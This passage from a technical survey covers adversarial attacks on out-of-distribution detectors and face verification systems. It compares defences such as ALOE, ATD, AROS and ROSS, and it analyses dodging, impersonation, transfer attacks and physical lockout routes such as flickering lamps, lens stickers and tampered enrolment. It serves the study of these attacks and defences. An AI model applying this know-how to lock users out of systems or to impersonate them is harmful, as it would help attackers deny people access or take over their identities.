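GOOD gives valid inputs no such guarantee. It trains on them without alterations, so nothing limits how far an attacker can lower the network's confidence on them. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that applying the cap to every novelty could leave the network with low confidence on a significant part of the valid data, because some of the training novelties look like valid inputs. They therefore developed versions that apply the cap only to the easier novelties, which were the easiest 80% in the chimpanzee example.

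A designer could use the same bounds in the other direction to protect valid inputs. With ten classes and a threshold of 0.9, the designer would have to prove that the correct class's raw output always exceeds every other by at least 4.4. Training a network to satisfy such proofs around valid inputs usually lowers accuracy a lot, whereas GOOD lost almost none, which gives designers a practical reason to protect novelties first.

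### Training on both kinds of altered input

Chen and colleagues proposed a two-sided defence, ALOE, which trains on altered valid inputs and altered novelties together. It looks for network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$
\min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{valid}} \max_{\delta}\left[-\log F_\theta(x+\delta)_y\right] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{novel}} \max_{\delta}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log F_\theta(x+\delta)_i\right]
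$$

where $F_\theta(x)_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$, $y$ is the correct class and every change $\delta$ stays within the budget. Each training round has two stages. PGD first finds the change to each valid input that most reduces the probability of its correct class, and the change to each novelty that takes its probabilities furthest from uniform. The network's parameters then move so as to reduce both kinds of damage. The weight $\lambda$, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.5, determines how much the novelties count.

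The first term targets the classifier's error, but it also protects the detector's score. If the correct class still has a probability of 0.9 after the worst change, the largest probability is at least 0.9, so a detector whose threshold is 0.9 or lower accepts the input.

Chen and colleagues compared ALOE with training methods that leave out one or more of its parts. They used the softmax score on CIFAR-10 and altered both valid inputs and novelties by up to 1/255.

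| Training | Valid inputs in training | Novelties in training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | None | 0.916 | 0.103 |
| Outlier exposure | Unaltered | Unaltered | 0.985 | 0.251 |
| ADV | Altered | None | 0.872 | 0.667 |
| AOE | Altered | Unaltered | 0.978 | 0.784 |
| ALOE | Altered | Altered | 0.983 | 0.913 |

Training on altered valid inputs accounts for most of the gain. It raises the AUROC from 0.103 to 0.667 without any novelties, while adding unaltered novelties to ordinary training gives only 0.251.

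A budget of one brightness level is very small, however. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained and attacked ALOE with a budget of 8/255. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.843 without an attack, 0.664 when the attack altered valid inputs, 0.538 when it altered novelties and 0.287 when it altered both. ALOE therefore kept some resistance to forced rejection on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its AUROC fell below chance in all three attacks.

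Detectors trained on only one class have no novelties to train on, so Lo and colleagues alter only valid inputs during training and deal with novelties through the design of the autoencoder. Their defence, PrincipaLS, forces the compressed version of every image into a small space learned from the known class. If that class is the digit 8, the autoencoder reconstructs every image as an 8, so an altered 8 still resembles its reconstruction but any other digit does not.

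### ATD and the space between valid inputs and novelties

Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own defence, ATD, has three networks. A feature extractor, which other researchers' adversarial training has already made robust on valid inputs, converts an image into a list of features. A discriminator reads the features and decides whether the image is valid. During training, a generator invents features that the discriminator might mistake for those of a valid image, which gives it a wider variety of novelties than a fixed collection could. The training objective is

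$$
\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{valid}} \log \min_{x'} D(f(x')) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{novel}} \log\left(1-\max_{x'} D(f(x'))\right) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{z} \log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)
$$

Here $f$ is the extractor, $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of how likely the input is to be valid, $G$ is the generator, $z$ is random noise, and $x'$ is any altered version of the image within the budget. The discriminator therefore trains on valid images altered to look as invalid as possible and real novelties altered to look as valid as possible. The generated features need no further alteration, because the generator is already trained to produce features that fool the discriminator.

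On CIFAR-10, ATD's AUROC was 0.943 without an attack. With changes of up to 8/255, it fell to 0.837 when the attack altered valid inputs, 0.862 when it altered novelties and 0.693 when it altered both. The corresponding figures on CIFAR-100 were 0.877, 0.734, 0.739 and 0.553. Much of this robustness comes from the extractor. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary one, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.263 for altered valid inputs and 0.147 for altered novelties.

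Two-sided training has a built-in conflict, because moving the boundary away from valid inputs moves it closer to novelties. Suppose inputs lie on a line, with valid inputs at 0 or below and novelties at 3 or above, and the detector rejects everything beyond 1.5. An attacker needs a change of 1.5 to get the valid input at 0 rejected or the novelty at 3 accepted. Moving the boundary to 2 protects the valid input better, but a change of 1 is then enough to get the novelty accepted. If the attacker can change inputs by 2, no boundary protects against both attacks.

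Azizmalayeri and colleagues demonstrated this by placing valid inputs and novelties in separate areas of a plane and training small networks to tell them apart, altering different groups by up to 1 unit during training. When they altered only the valid inputs, the network left a wide margin around them, but a narrower one on the side facing the novelties. When they altered only the novelties, the boundary on that side moved closer to the valid inputs, which made those inputs easier to push across it. When they altered both, the margin around the valid inputs grew mainly in directions where there were no novelties. They concluded that robustness for one group can conflict with robustness for the other, and that the designer must choose $\alpha$, the weight on real novelties, carefully.

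The line also helps explain why ATD does much worse when the attacker alters both valid inputs and novelties, which, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out, effectively doubles the budget. With a budget of 2, an attacker can move the valid input from 0 to 2. A boundary at 1.5 then rejects it, but it still ranks ahead of every unaltered novelty. If the attacker also moves the novelty from 3 to 1, the ranking reverses.

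ATD resisted attacks better when the attacker had no access to it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues made one-step FGSM images against seven other detectors and tested ATD on them. When the valid inputs were altered, ATD's AUROC never fell below 0.894.

### Newer trained defences and the attacks used on them

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, reported much better results with a defence called AROS. It treats an image's features as the starting point of a system that changes over time, and trains the system to bring nearby starting points to the same resting point. Valid inputs and novelties have different resting points. If the features still lead to the same resting point after an attacker's change, the effect of the change fades as the system runs. AROS needs no collection of novelties, because it samples artificial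 ones from parts of the feature space where valid inputs are rare.

Mirzaei and Mathis used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the novel ones, altered images from both by up to 8/255, and ran PGD for 1,000 steps. They also used Adaptive AutoAttack, a set of attacks that adjusts its search as it runs.

| Defence | AUROC, no attack | PGD, both altered | Adaptive AutoAttack, both altered |
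|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.942 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| ALOE | 0.788 | 0.161 | 0.115 |
| ATD | 0.820 | 0.371 | 0.348 |
| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.764 |

ATD's 0.371 is far below the 0.693 that Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured with both groups altered. Mirzaei and Mathis attribute the difference to the novelties. The earlier figure averages several collections, including handwritten digits, which are easy to tell from CIFAR-10 photographs, while CIFAR-100 photographs resemble them much more closely. The figures are therefore comparable only within a test.

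Because Mirzaei and Mathis altered both groups together, AROS would probably score at least 0.80 against an attacker who altered only valid inputs.

When AROS was trained without the part that creates the stable resting points, its AUROC under PGD fell from 0.801 to 0.176. A system with such points may also flatten the gradient that PGD follows, so PGD could fail even when a harmful change exists. The standard version of AutoAttack, which includes a search that needs no gradient, lowered the AUROC only to 0.789. This makes a hidden weakness less likely but doesn't rule one out.

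Li, Chang and Chen (2025) explicitly address false rejections in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. They criticise earlier detectors for treating altered valid images as novelties, raising needless alarms. Their defence, SaGD, maps images onto two curved spaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space, and scores each image by its distance from nearby training images in those spaces. It trains on altered valid images. Because adversarial training otherwise tends to converge badly, it also favours network parameters for which small adjustments hardly affect the training error.

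SaGD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.958 without an attack and 0.947 under PGD at 8/255. Under the same attack, ATD scored 0.796 and ATOM 0.726. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC averaged about 0.88 across unaltered images and five kinds of attack.

These figures look better than those for AROS, but the attacks were probably much weaker. Li and colleagues used ten-step attacks from a standard toolbox, which aim to change a classifier's prediction, whereas SaGD accepts or rejects inputs by distance. ATOM's results suggest how much the choice of attack matters. ATOM scored 0.726 in Li and colleagues' PGD test but only 0.067 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detector's score directly with the same budget. The two tests used different novelties, which may explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it. Li and colleagues also don't report forced rejections and forced acceptances separately, so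 SaGD's resistance to forced rejection is uncertain.

Another defence, OSAD, had been tested by its designers only with attacks on the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.813 under such an attack and 0.544 under an attack on the detector.

### Smoothing the score with noisy copies

Stoica and colleagues developed ROSS, which works with a network that has already finished training. It adds a second layer of checking to an existing score, such as softmax or fDBD, in four steps:

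1. Make 25 copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Compute the existing score for every copy and take the median, $m$.
3. Measure how unstable the scores are by taking the median of their distances from $m$. Call this $s$.
4. If $m$ is above a cutoff $c$, add a bonus that grows as $s$ shrinks.

The designer sets $c$ so that 95% of unaltered valid inputs have a median above it. The final score is

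$$S = \min(c, m) + \max(0, m-c)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is usually 0.05. Suppose five copies score 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95, and the cutoff is 0.70. The median is 0.90, and the distances from it have a median of 0.05, so the final score is 0.70 + 0.20 × 2 = 1.10. An input with the same median but an instability of 0.20 gets only 0.95. Stoica and colleagues reward stability because they found that noise usually changes the scores of novelties more than those of valid inputs.

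If the acceptance threshold is set at $c$, an input's final score is above the threshold exactly when its median is, so the stability bonus changes how inputs rank but not which ones are accepted. Only the median protects a user at that threshold, because an attacker has to push the scores of at least 13 of the 25 copies below $c$.

The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 for fDBD alone, with ROSS, and with PRO, an earlier method that also alters each input before scoring it.

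| Detector | 4/255, valid inputs lowered | 4/255, novelties raised | 8/255, valid inputs lowered | 8/255, novelties raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD | 0.589 | 0.435 | 0.355 | 0.179 |
| fDBD with PRO | 0.724 | 0.476 | 0.541 | 0.196 |
| fDBD with ROSS | 0.743 | 0.746 | 0.591 | 0.588 |

PRO's weakness is the reverse of ATOM's. It resists forced rejections almost as well as ROSS does but offers little protection against forced acceptances. PRO searches around each input for a lower score and uses that score, which usually drops further for novelties than for valid inputs. If an attacker has already lowered a valid input's score, PRO may not be able to lower it much further. But when an attacker uses a large change to raise a novelty's score, PRO's small steps can't fully undo the increase.

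ROSS performs almost the same under both attacks, but its result of 0.59 is only slightly better than chance. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, its result fell below chance, to 0.426 when the attack lowered the scores of valid inputs and 0.447 when it raised the scores of novelties.

The balance between the two directions also depends on the noise level. Stoica and colleagues tested different noise levels with GEN, a score based on how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread. The next table gives the noise as a standard deviation on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

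| Noise | No attack | 8/255, valid inputs lowered | 8/255, novelties raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

Extra noise mainly helps against forced acceptance. Raising the noise level from 0.05 to 0.1, the setting that Stoica and colleagues chose, increases the AUROC by 0.10 when the attacker alters novelties but by only 0.02 when the attacker alters valid inputs. It also lowers the AUROC by 0.05 when nobody attacks. A designer who worried only about users being locked out might therefore prefer 0.05.

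### Attackers who know about the smoothing

In their main tests, Stoica and colleagues attacked the existing score on a single copy of the image, not the final ROSS score. An attacker who knows about the noise could instead look for a change that works across many noisy copies, usually by averaging the gradient over random draws of the noise. This technique is called expectation over transformation.

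Stoica and colleagues argue in the appendix that this would not help, because the noise in ROSS is fairly weak and the plain gradient is more precise. When they tried it on CIFAR-10 with five noisy copies instead of 25 and a budget of 4/255, the AUROC was about 0.03 higher than under the plain attack. Attacks without gradient access also did not reliably lower ROSS's performance within a budget of 8/255.

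These results give ROSS only limited support. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the plain attack, so a tailored attack that does worse isn't exploiting that knowledge. It may need more noisy copies per step, more steps or a different objective. The main figures are therefore best read as upper limits on ROSS's performance against a capable attacker.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, October 2026) shows what can happen to a stability signal when an attacker optimises against it. Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to each image, including a slight rotation, blur and JPEG compression, and scored the image by how often the predicted class stayed the same and how little the confidence changed. They then tested whether this score could separate unaltered images from ones that PGD had altered to fool the classifier.

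Their attacker maximised the classifier's error minus a penalty for instability. The table shows the results at 4/255 on four CIFAR-10 networks. Here the AUROC is the probability that an unaltered image looks more stable than an attacked one.

| Weight of the penalty | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC of the stability score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 |

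With the heaviest penalty, attacked images looked more stable than unaltered ones, but hardly any still fooled the classifier. The middle setting is more useful to an attacker, who could still change 70% of predictions while making the score much less reliable. Kalita and Singh didn't try stronger objectives and don't claim that the score is robust.

Kalita and Singh's test differs from an attack on ROSS because it concerns fooled classifiers rather than novelties. It also leaves out attackers who want a user rejected. The attacker in their test had to change the prediction while keeping it stable, and these two aims conflicted. If a system rejects unstable images, an attacker trying to force a rejection doesn't face this conflict. They can leave the prediction alone and only have to make a valid image look unstable, for example by moving it close to the boundary between two classes.

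## Face verification: making a genuine user fail to match

Face verification checks a person's claimed identity by comparing a new photograph with one taken at enrolment. The matching rule accepts or rejects the user directly, without a separate monitor. An attacker can use the same kind of search that works on monitors to make the rule reject a genuine user.

### From camera image to decision

A typical system processes a photograph in four steps:

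1. A face detector finds the face, and the system crops, aligns and resizes it.
2. A liveness check decides whether the camera is looking at a real person or at a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. Some systems also check the image quality.
3. A neural network turns the face into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for all photographs of the same person.
4. The system compares the embedding with the user's template, which is the embedding stored at enrolment, and accepts the user if the two are similar enough.

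Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, tried to get printed photographs accepted, and counted an attempt as a failure if any stage rejected it. An attacker who wants a genuine user turned away needs only one stage to reject the image, whereas an impostor has to pass them all. A box monitor is similar in that it rejects an input that breaks any one of its bounds.

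Even without an attacker, lighting or something worn on the face can stop people from unlocking their own phones, as Zhang and Sun (2025) point out in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*. Most research on deliberate attacks concerns the embedding and the comparison.

### A cap round each template

Most systems compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity,

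$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Since only direction matters, each embedding can be treated as a point on a sphere of radius 1. A system that accepts similarities above a threshold $\tau$ accepts every point within an angle of $\arccos\tau$ of the template. These points form a cap on the sphere, like the part of the globe north of a given latitude.

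*AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019) used a threshold of 0.28 for ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network. At this threshold, the system accepts 0.1% of impostor pairs (photographs of two different people), and the cap of accepted embeddings reaches 73.7° from the template. On a globe, a cap this size centred on the North Pole would reach down to about 16° latitude and cover 36% of the surface. But in 512 dimensions, a common size for an embedding, a random direction would fall inside the cap less than once in ten billion tries. Impostors' faces fall inside much more often, once in a thousand, because their embeddings are not random directions.

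Some systems instead use the squared distance between the points, which equals $2 - 2s$ and so gives the same cap. In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) chose the distance threshold that made ArcFace most accurate on a standard collection of photographs. Their threshold, 1.432, corresponds to a similarity of 0.284, almost the same as Deb and colleagues' threshold.

The cap is an enclosing region, like the distance detector's ellipsoid, so a user's embedding can leave it in any direction, while a stranger's has to move towards one particular template to enter it. PGD can follow the gradient of the similarity, as it follows the gradient of an OOD detector's score.

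Other parts do not carry over. A monitor checks a classifier's prediction, but in verification the user claims an identity, for example with a badge, and the system compares the photograph only with that person's template. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar's requirement that the predicted class stay the same therefore has no counterpart. A monitor's designer also derives the region from many training examples of a class, whereas a cap may be centred on a single enrolment photograph and has the same radius for every user. Finally, the network usually learned from photographs of other people, so enrolled users are as new to it as strangers are, and an impostor is not a novelty in the earlier sense.

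Caps can also overlap, as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*. Suppose Alice's and Bob's templates are perpendicular. An embedding halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so a system with a threshold of 0.28 would accept it as either person. With 12 mutually perpendicular templates, a single embedding could have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.289, to each, which would put it inside all 12 caps. So if someone alters a picture of Bob until the system accepts it as Alice, the system may still accept it as Bob.

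### Lowering one score or raising the other

Let $f$ be the network and $t$ Alice's template. A new photograph $x$ of Alice forms a genuine pair with her enrolment photograph, and a photograph $y$ of Bob forms an impostor pair with it. Within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker solves one of two problems:

$$
\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} s\bigl(f(x+\delta),\,t\bigr)
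\qquad\text{or}\qquad
\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} s\bigl(f(y+\delta),\,t\bigr)
$$

An attack that makes a genuine user fail to match, which many papers call dodging, evasion or obfuscation, succeeds if the score falls to the threshold or below, while impersonation succeeds if the score rises above it.

An attacker who wants a genuine user rejected doesn't need that user's enrolled template, whereas an impersonator needs at least a photograph of the target to know which way to move the embedding. Deb and colleagues push the altered photograph's embedding away from that of the original, which also tends to move it away from those of other photographs of the same person. PGD has to start this search from a random change within the allowed size, because an image's similarity to itself is 1, the highest possible value, and so the gradient at the original is zero.

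To see how the threshold affects both attacks, suppose Alice's new photograph scores 0.47 against her template and Bob's scores 0.05. The first number is a rough estimate of a genuine score, based on *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025). In one of the paper's tests with ArcFace, the attack left the embeddings almost unchanged, and photographs had an average similarity of 0.47 to others of the same person. The second number is an illustrative value for two unrelated faces.

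| Threshold | Alice's score must fall by | Angle to move | Bob's score must rise by | Angle to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.32 | 19.4° | 0.10 | 5.8° |
| 0.28 | 0.19 | 11.8° | 0.23 | 13.4° |
| 0.40 | 0.07 | 4.5° | 0.35 | 20.7° |

If the threshold is raised from 0.28 to 0.40, the drop in similarity score needed to lock Alice out shrinks by almost two-thirds, and the rise Bob needs to be accepted grows by about half. Tightening the threshold to keep impostors out therefore makes it easier to force a false rejection.

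As with a box monitor, small contributions from many pixels add up. A colour photograph of 112 × 112 pixels, a common input size, has 37,632 values, so Alice's score falls by 0.19 if each contributes only about 0.000005 on average.

### Which direction needs the smaller change

Yang and colleagues measured both attacks on 15 face recognition networks with full access to each. They used pairs of photographs from LFW, a collection of 13,233 photographs of faces from the web. They altered one photograph in each pair to lower the scores of genuine pairs and raise those of impostor pairs, and searched for the smallest budget that changed each decision. The table shows the median budget in brightness levels for four of the networks under a 20-step attack similar to PGD, with thresholds given as cosine similarities.

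| Network | Threshold | Genuine pair rejected | Impostor pair accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| ArcFace | 0.28 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| MobileFace | 0.21 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| AM-IR | 0.46 | 1.41 | 0.92 |

Impersonation (getting an impostor pair accepted) took a smaller change than dodging (getting a genuine pair rejected) on 14 of the 15 networks, all except FaceNet. These figures contradict Yang and colleagues' conclusion that impersonation is harder.

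The position of the threshold may explain the result. In the worked example, Bob's score had to rise by 0.23 to reach a threshold of 0.28. If a genuine pair scores above 0.51, its score must fall by more than 0.23 before the pair is rejected, and many pairs of clear photographs may score that high. FaceNet has the second-highest threshold of the 15, which would put it closer to the scores of genuine pairs. But AM-IR has the highest threshold and shows the usual order, so the scores typical of each network must matter too.

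The difference matters little in practice for an attacker with full access. In this test, the median change was below two brightness levels in both directions on every network, while studies of face recognition often allow eight or more.

Adversarial training raised these figures considerably. For a network trained this way with ArcFace's objective, forcing a rejection took a median change of 9.89 levels, and forcing an acceptance took 11.42. But the network classified only 87.7% of unaltered pairs correctly, compared with 99.7% for an ordinary network with the same objective.

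High accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't prevent such attacks. *StyleAT* (2026) tested seven networks, all more than 99% accurate on unaltered images, against semantic attacks, which change meaningful features of a face instead of adding pixel noise. One network's accuracy fell from 100% to 32.0% as the attack budget grew. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the attack caused false rejections or false matches.

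Deb and colleagues had found the opposite order to Yang and colleagues. Their method, AdvFaces, trains a second network to draw a faint mask that changes mainly the eyebrows, eyes and nose. Once trained, the network makes an altered image in about 0.01 seconds, without a new search for each photograph. They trained it against FaceNet alone and tested it on LFW photographs with FaceNet and four other matchers, two of them commercial products. The thresholds allowed 0.1% false acceptances.

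| Matcher | Genuine pairs rejected | Impostor pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (used in training) | 99.7% | 20.9% |
| SphereFace | 97.2% | 20.2% |
| ArcFace | 64.5% | 24.3% |
| Commercial matcher A | 83.0% | 20.8% |
| Commercial matcher B | 60.7% | 19.9% |

Forced rejections succeeded far more often than impersonations on all five matchers, even though Deb and colleagues allowed larger masks for impersonation. Part of the gap probably comes from the method. To impersonate someone, the mask network has to move a face in a single pass towards whichever target it receives. When Deb and colleagues ran PGD on FaceNet instead, 76.8% of impersonations and 99.7% of forced rejections succeeded. The remaining gap fits Yang and colleagues' results, since FaceNet was the only network on which they found rejection easier to cause than impersonation.

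### Matchers the attacker cannot inspect

The AdvFaces results for the four matchers other than FaceNet show how well images crafted on a substitute network transfer to matchers that the attacker cannot inspect. Yang and colleagues also sent images crafted on open networks, with a limit of eight brightness levels, to a commercial service from Microsoft. They succeeded in 76.7% of attempts to get a genuine pair rejected and 65.0% of attempts to get an impostor pair accepted. With full access to the network, they had found it easier to get an impostor pair accepted.

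A likely reason is that forcing a rejection needs less precision than impersonation. Different networks place the same face in different directions, so a change that moves an embedding towards Alice's template on one network may miss her cap on another. A change that disrupts a user's features can move the embedding out of that user's cap in any direction.

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that invited teams to build matchers that could withstand attacks. The organisers crafted the attacks on an ArcFace network that was not among the entries. The hidden test set had 11,000 genuine pairs and 100,000 impostor pairs of good-quality photographs, similar to those in visa applications. The organisers used two of the attack methods, PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM, both to make genuine pairs fail to match and to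 make impostor pairs match. PI-FGSM applies noise in patches, and SI-FGSM combines gradients from several scaled copies of the image.

| Entry | Error rate without attack | PI-FGSM, rejection | PI-FGSM, acceptance | SI-FGSM, rejection | SI-FGSM, acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 4.1% | 40.6% | 19.8% | 14.0% | 6.1% |
| Gradient Ascent-0 | 12.9% | 27.6% | 13.9% | 20.8% | 10.9% |
| Gradient Ascent-1 | 13.1% | 30.5% | 14.1% | 21.9% | 11.2% |
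| SaeidUCC | 39.2% | 41.2% | 46.8% | 41.3% | 47.1% |

The second column gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false rejections and false acceptances are equally common. For the first three entries, the attacks forced rejections about twice as often as acceptances. Tremoço and colleagues say that this held for all teams, but the reverse was true of the fourth entry. That entry is weak evidence, because its system misjudged about 39% of pairs even without an attack.

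If the two Gradient Ascent entries used thresholds near the point of equal error, they would have accepted about 13% of impostor pairs even without an attack. In that case, the impersonation attacks achieved almost nothing against them, while the attacks on genuine pairs roughly doubled the number of rejections. Tremoço and colleagues do not give the perturbation budgets, so readers cannot tell from these figures how visible the changes were.

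Visible damage was even more effective. The winning entry rejected 71.1% of genuine pairs when a grid of black lines was drawn over the face, and 81.8% when the most significant bits of the pixel values were corrupted. Neither method needs a gradient or a substitute network. Tremoço and colleagues did not use either method for impersonation, where random damage is of little use.

The substitute also has to prepare the face in the same way as the real system. Croft and colleagues tested this with attacks that lower genuine scores. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities by up to 8 or 12 brightness levels, depending on the method, and used ArcFace for both the attack and the matcher. At least 99% of attacks succeeded when the attack and the matcher also used the same face detector. When the detectors differed, the success rate fell as low as 22%, because the matcher received a different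 crop of the face.

An attacker can prepare for this uncertainty by optimising the change over crops from several detectors and several ways of resizing the image. When Croft and colleagues did this, the success rate in one of the harder cases rose from 66% to 90%. Their thresholds accepted 5% of impostor pairs, which is lenient for a system that controls a door. A stricter threshold would make the same images more likely to be rejected.

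Running the face detector again on the altered image can weaken an attack, even if it is the same detector. The altered pixels slightly shifted the area that the detector identified as the face, and for one method this raised the average similarity between the altered and original images from −0.58 to −0.30. Both values are far below a typical match threshold. Croft and colleagues held the crop fixed in their main tests, so those results somewhat overstate the strength of the attacks.

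### Why it is hard to impersonate a chosen person invisibly

An impersonator needs a particular person's access rights, so he often can't choose the easiest target. Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) measured how much this restriction matters in *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*. They had full access to the network they attacked, VGG-Face, which classifies photographs of 2,622 celebrities. They measured the size of a change by its root mean square, roughly the typical change per pixel value, and found that changes above 2 brightness levels were easy to see.

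An impersonator does better with a target who already looks like him. With a limit of 1.5, a randomly chosen attacker could pass for a randomly chosen target 10.4% of the time, but among young white men the rate was 25.7%. At a limit of 2, young white men could pass for young white women or older white men in about 40% of cases, and for young black men in 31.9%.

The change also has to work on more than one photograph, because a camera never captures exactly the same image twice. Li and colleagues searched for a single change that would make several photographs of the attacker match the target. At a limit of 2, the success rate was 39.9% for one photograph, 2.3% for two and 0.6% for three.

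Impersonation was even harder to transfer to another network. Li and colleagues took 10,000 images that fooled VGG-Face and gave them to a second network, AlexNet. AlexNet recognised none of the images as the intended victims, but it also misidentified most of the attackers. A failed impersonation may therefore still prevent recognition. They do not report how often AlexNet misidentified unaltered photographs, so the attack may not have caused all of these errors.

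Zhou and colleagues found almost the opposite in verification. They crafted images to impersonate a target on one network, then tested whether other networks still matched them to the attacker. They allowed changes of up to 10 brightness levels and set the match thresholds to give 0.1% false acceptances. When they crafted the images on MobileFace with one standard method, 99.2% escaped a match with the attacker on MobileFace itself, but only 18.2% did on FaceNet and 2.2% on a network called IR152.

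The different decision rules can explain this. A classifier outputs only one identity, so it misidentifies the attacker as soon as anyone else's output is higher. In verification, the attacker's embedding has to leave his own cap, and moving towards someone else's doesn't ensure that. Zhou and colleagues developed a method that optimizes for both impersonation and escape, which raised the two escape rates to 7.3% and 36.4% without reducing the success of impersonation. These low rates do not show that forced rejection is hard, because an attacker who only wants a failed match can use the whole perturbation budget to lower the genuine score.

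Newer methods weaken the limit on impersonation by redrawing the face instead of adding faint noise. *DiffAttack* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images, to make a face that looks natural but matches someone else. Face++, a commercial service, gave two of these images confidence scores of about 76 for a match with the target. Such images can differ from the original at many pixels and still look like ordinary photographs, so a small pixel budget is of little use for judging them.

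Impersonation rates also need a baseline, because only matches above the rate for unaltered photographs can be attributed to the attack. *Adv-TGD* (2026), another diffusion-based method, generates its images using three networks and tests them on an unseen fourth. Before any alteration, an average of 4.3% of its source photographs matched their targets, and the rate reached 13.6% for one combination of network and dataset.

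### Concealing oneself and locking out someone else

Two kinds of attacker want two images of the same person to fail to match. In self-concealment, a person alters their own image to avoid recognition, perhaps to protect their privacy or get past a watchlist. In a lockout, a third party alters someone else's image so that the system rejects that person. Both attacks lower the similarity score between the images, and the matcher has no way to identify who made the change.

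Most experiments study attacks by people who want to avoid being recognised. Croft and colleagues present their attacks as a way to protect photographs from unwanted recognition. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, used about 10,000 similarity scores from ArcFace to design a grey patch that a person wears on the forehead. The patch also worked against FaceNet, which they had not used in the design. Tremoço and colleagues instead define evasion as an attack on a legitimate user. In their example, an authorised person's image is altered so that it no longer matches, and the system denies access.

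Results for digital images transfer most directly, because a photograph that fails to match after a change of 1.5 brightness levels will fail whether its subject or an attacker made the change. Findings about the effect of a stricter threshold, the success of images crafted on another network, and how much the attack weakens when the face detectors differ also hold whoever made the change. AdvFaces also shows that an attacker needs only one photograph of the victim and a fraction of a second. The speed matters if the image has to be altered while the user waits.

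How well these results transfer to real use depends on the type of photograph. LFW and the celebrity collections contain varied poses and lighting, which can lower genuine scores and leave less distance to the threshold. A user at a door faces the camera and wants to be recognised, so an attacker may need a larger change. Tremoço and colleagues' visa-style photographs are probably closer to this situation. Average success rates also hide differences between users. Someone whose ordinary photographs barely match will be much easier to lock out than the average user.

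Disguises worn to hide from a camera, such as a patch on the forehead, are poorly suited to locking out a genuine user, because a user who wants to get in will take them off. The attacker therefore has to change the image without the user's help, by interfering with the lighting, the connection from the camera or the enrolment record.

Locking a user out is in some respects easier than hiding from a surveillance system. A person who is hiding may have to avoid matching every stored photograph of himself, while a lockout may involve only one template. A lockout also succeeds if the altered image fails the liveness or quality check, or matches a stranger, because the user still isn't verified as the person he claimed to be. At an unattended door, there is no guard to notice a visible change. But the user can try again, so an attacker who wants to keep him out has to spoil every new photograph.

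## Reaching the camera: light, intercepted images and tampered enrolment

An attacker can lock a user out by tampering with the light or the lens, altering the image on its way to the server, or corrupting the enrolled data so that the user's unaltered face no longer matches it. The table compares five ways of doing this.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Knowledge the attacker needs | Whom it affects | What a person could notice |
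|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickering lamp | Control of a lamp that lights the face | Almost none | Everyone at the device | Nothing in the room, but stripes in the recorded image |
| Sticker on the lens | A moment alone with the camera | Enough to design a pattern in advance | Everyone at the device | Dots on the lens |
| Interception | The connection between camera and server | The network or a good substitute | One chosen user, or everyone | Nothing, if the change is small |
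| Swapped enrolment photographs | The connection during registration | None | One user | Someone else's face among the photographs |
| Template updates | Repeated turns at the camera under the user's name | The matcher, the update rule and a photograph of the user | One user | A printed face or odd glasses held up to the camera |

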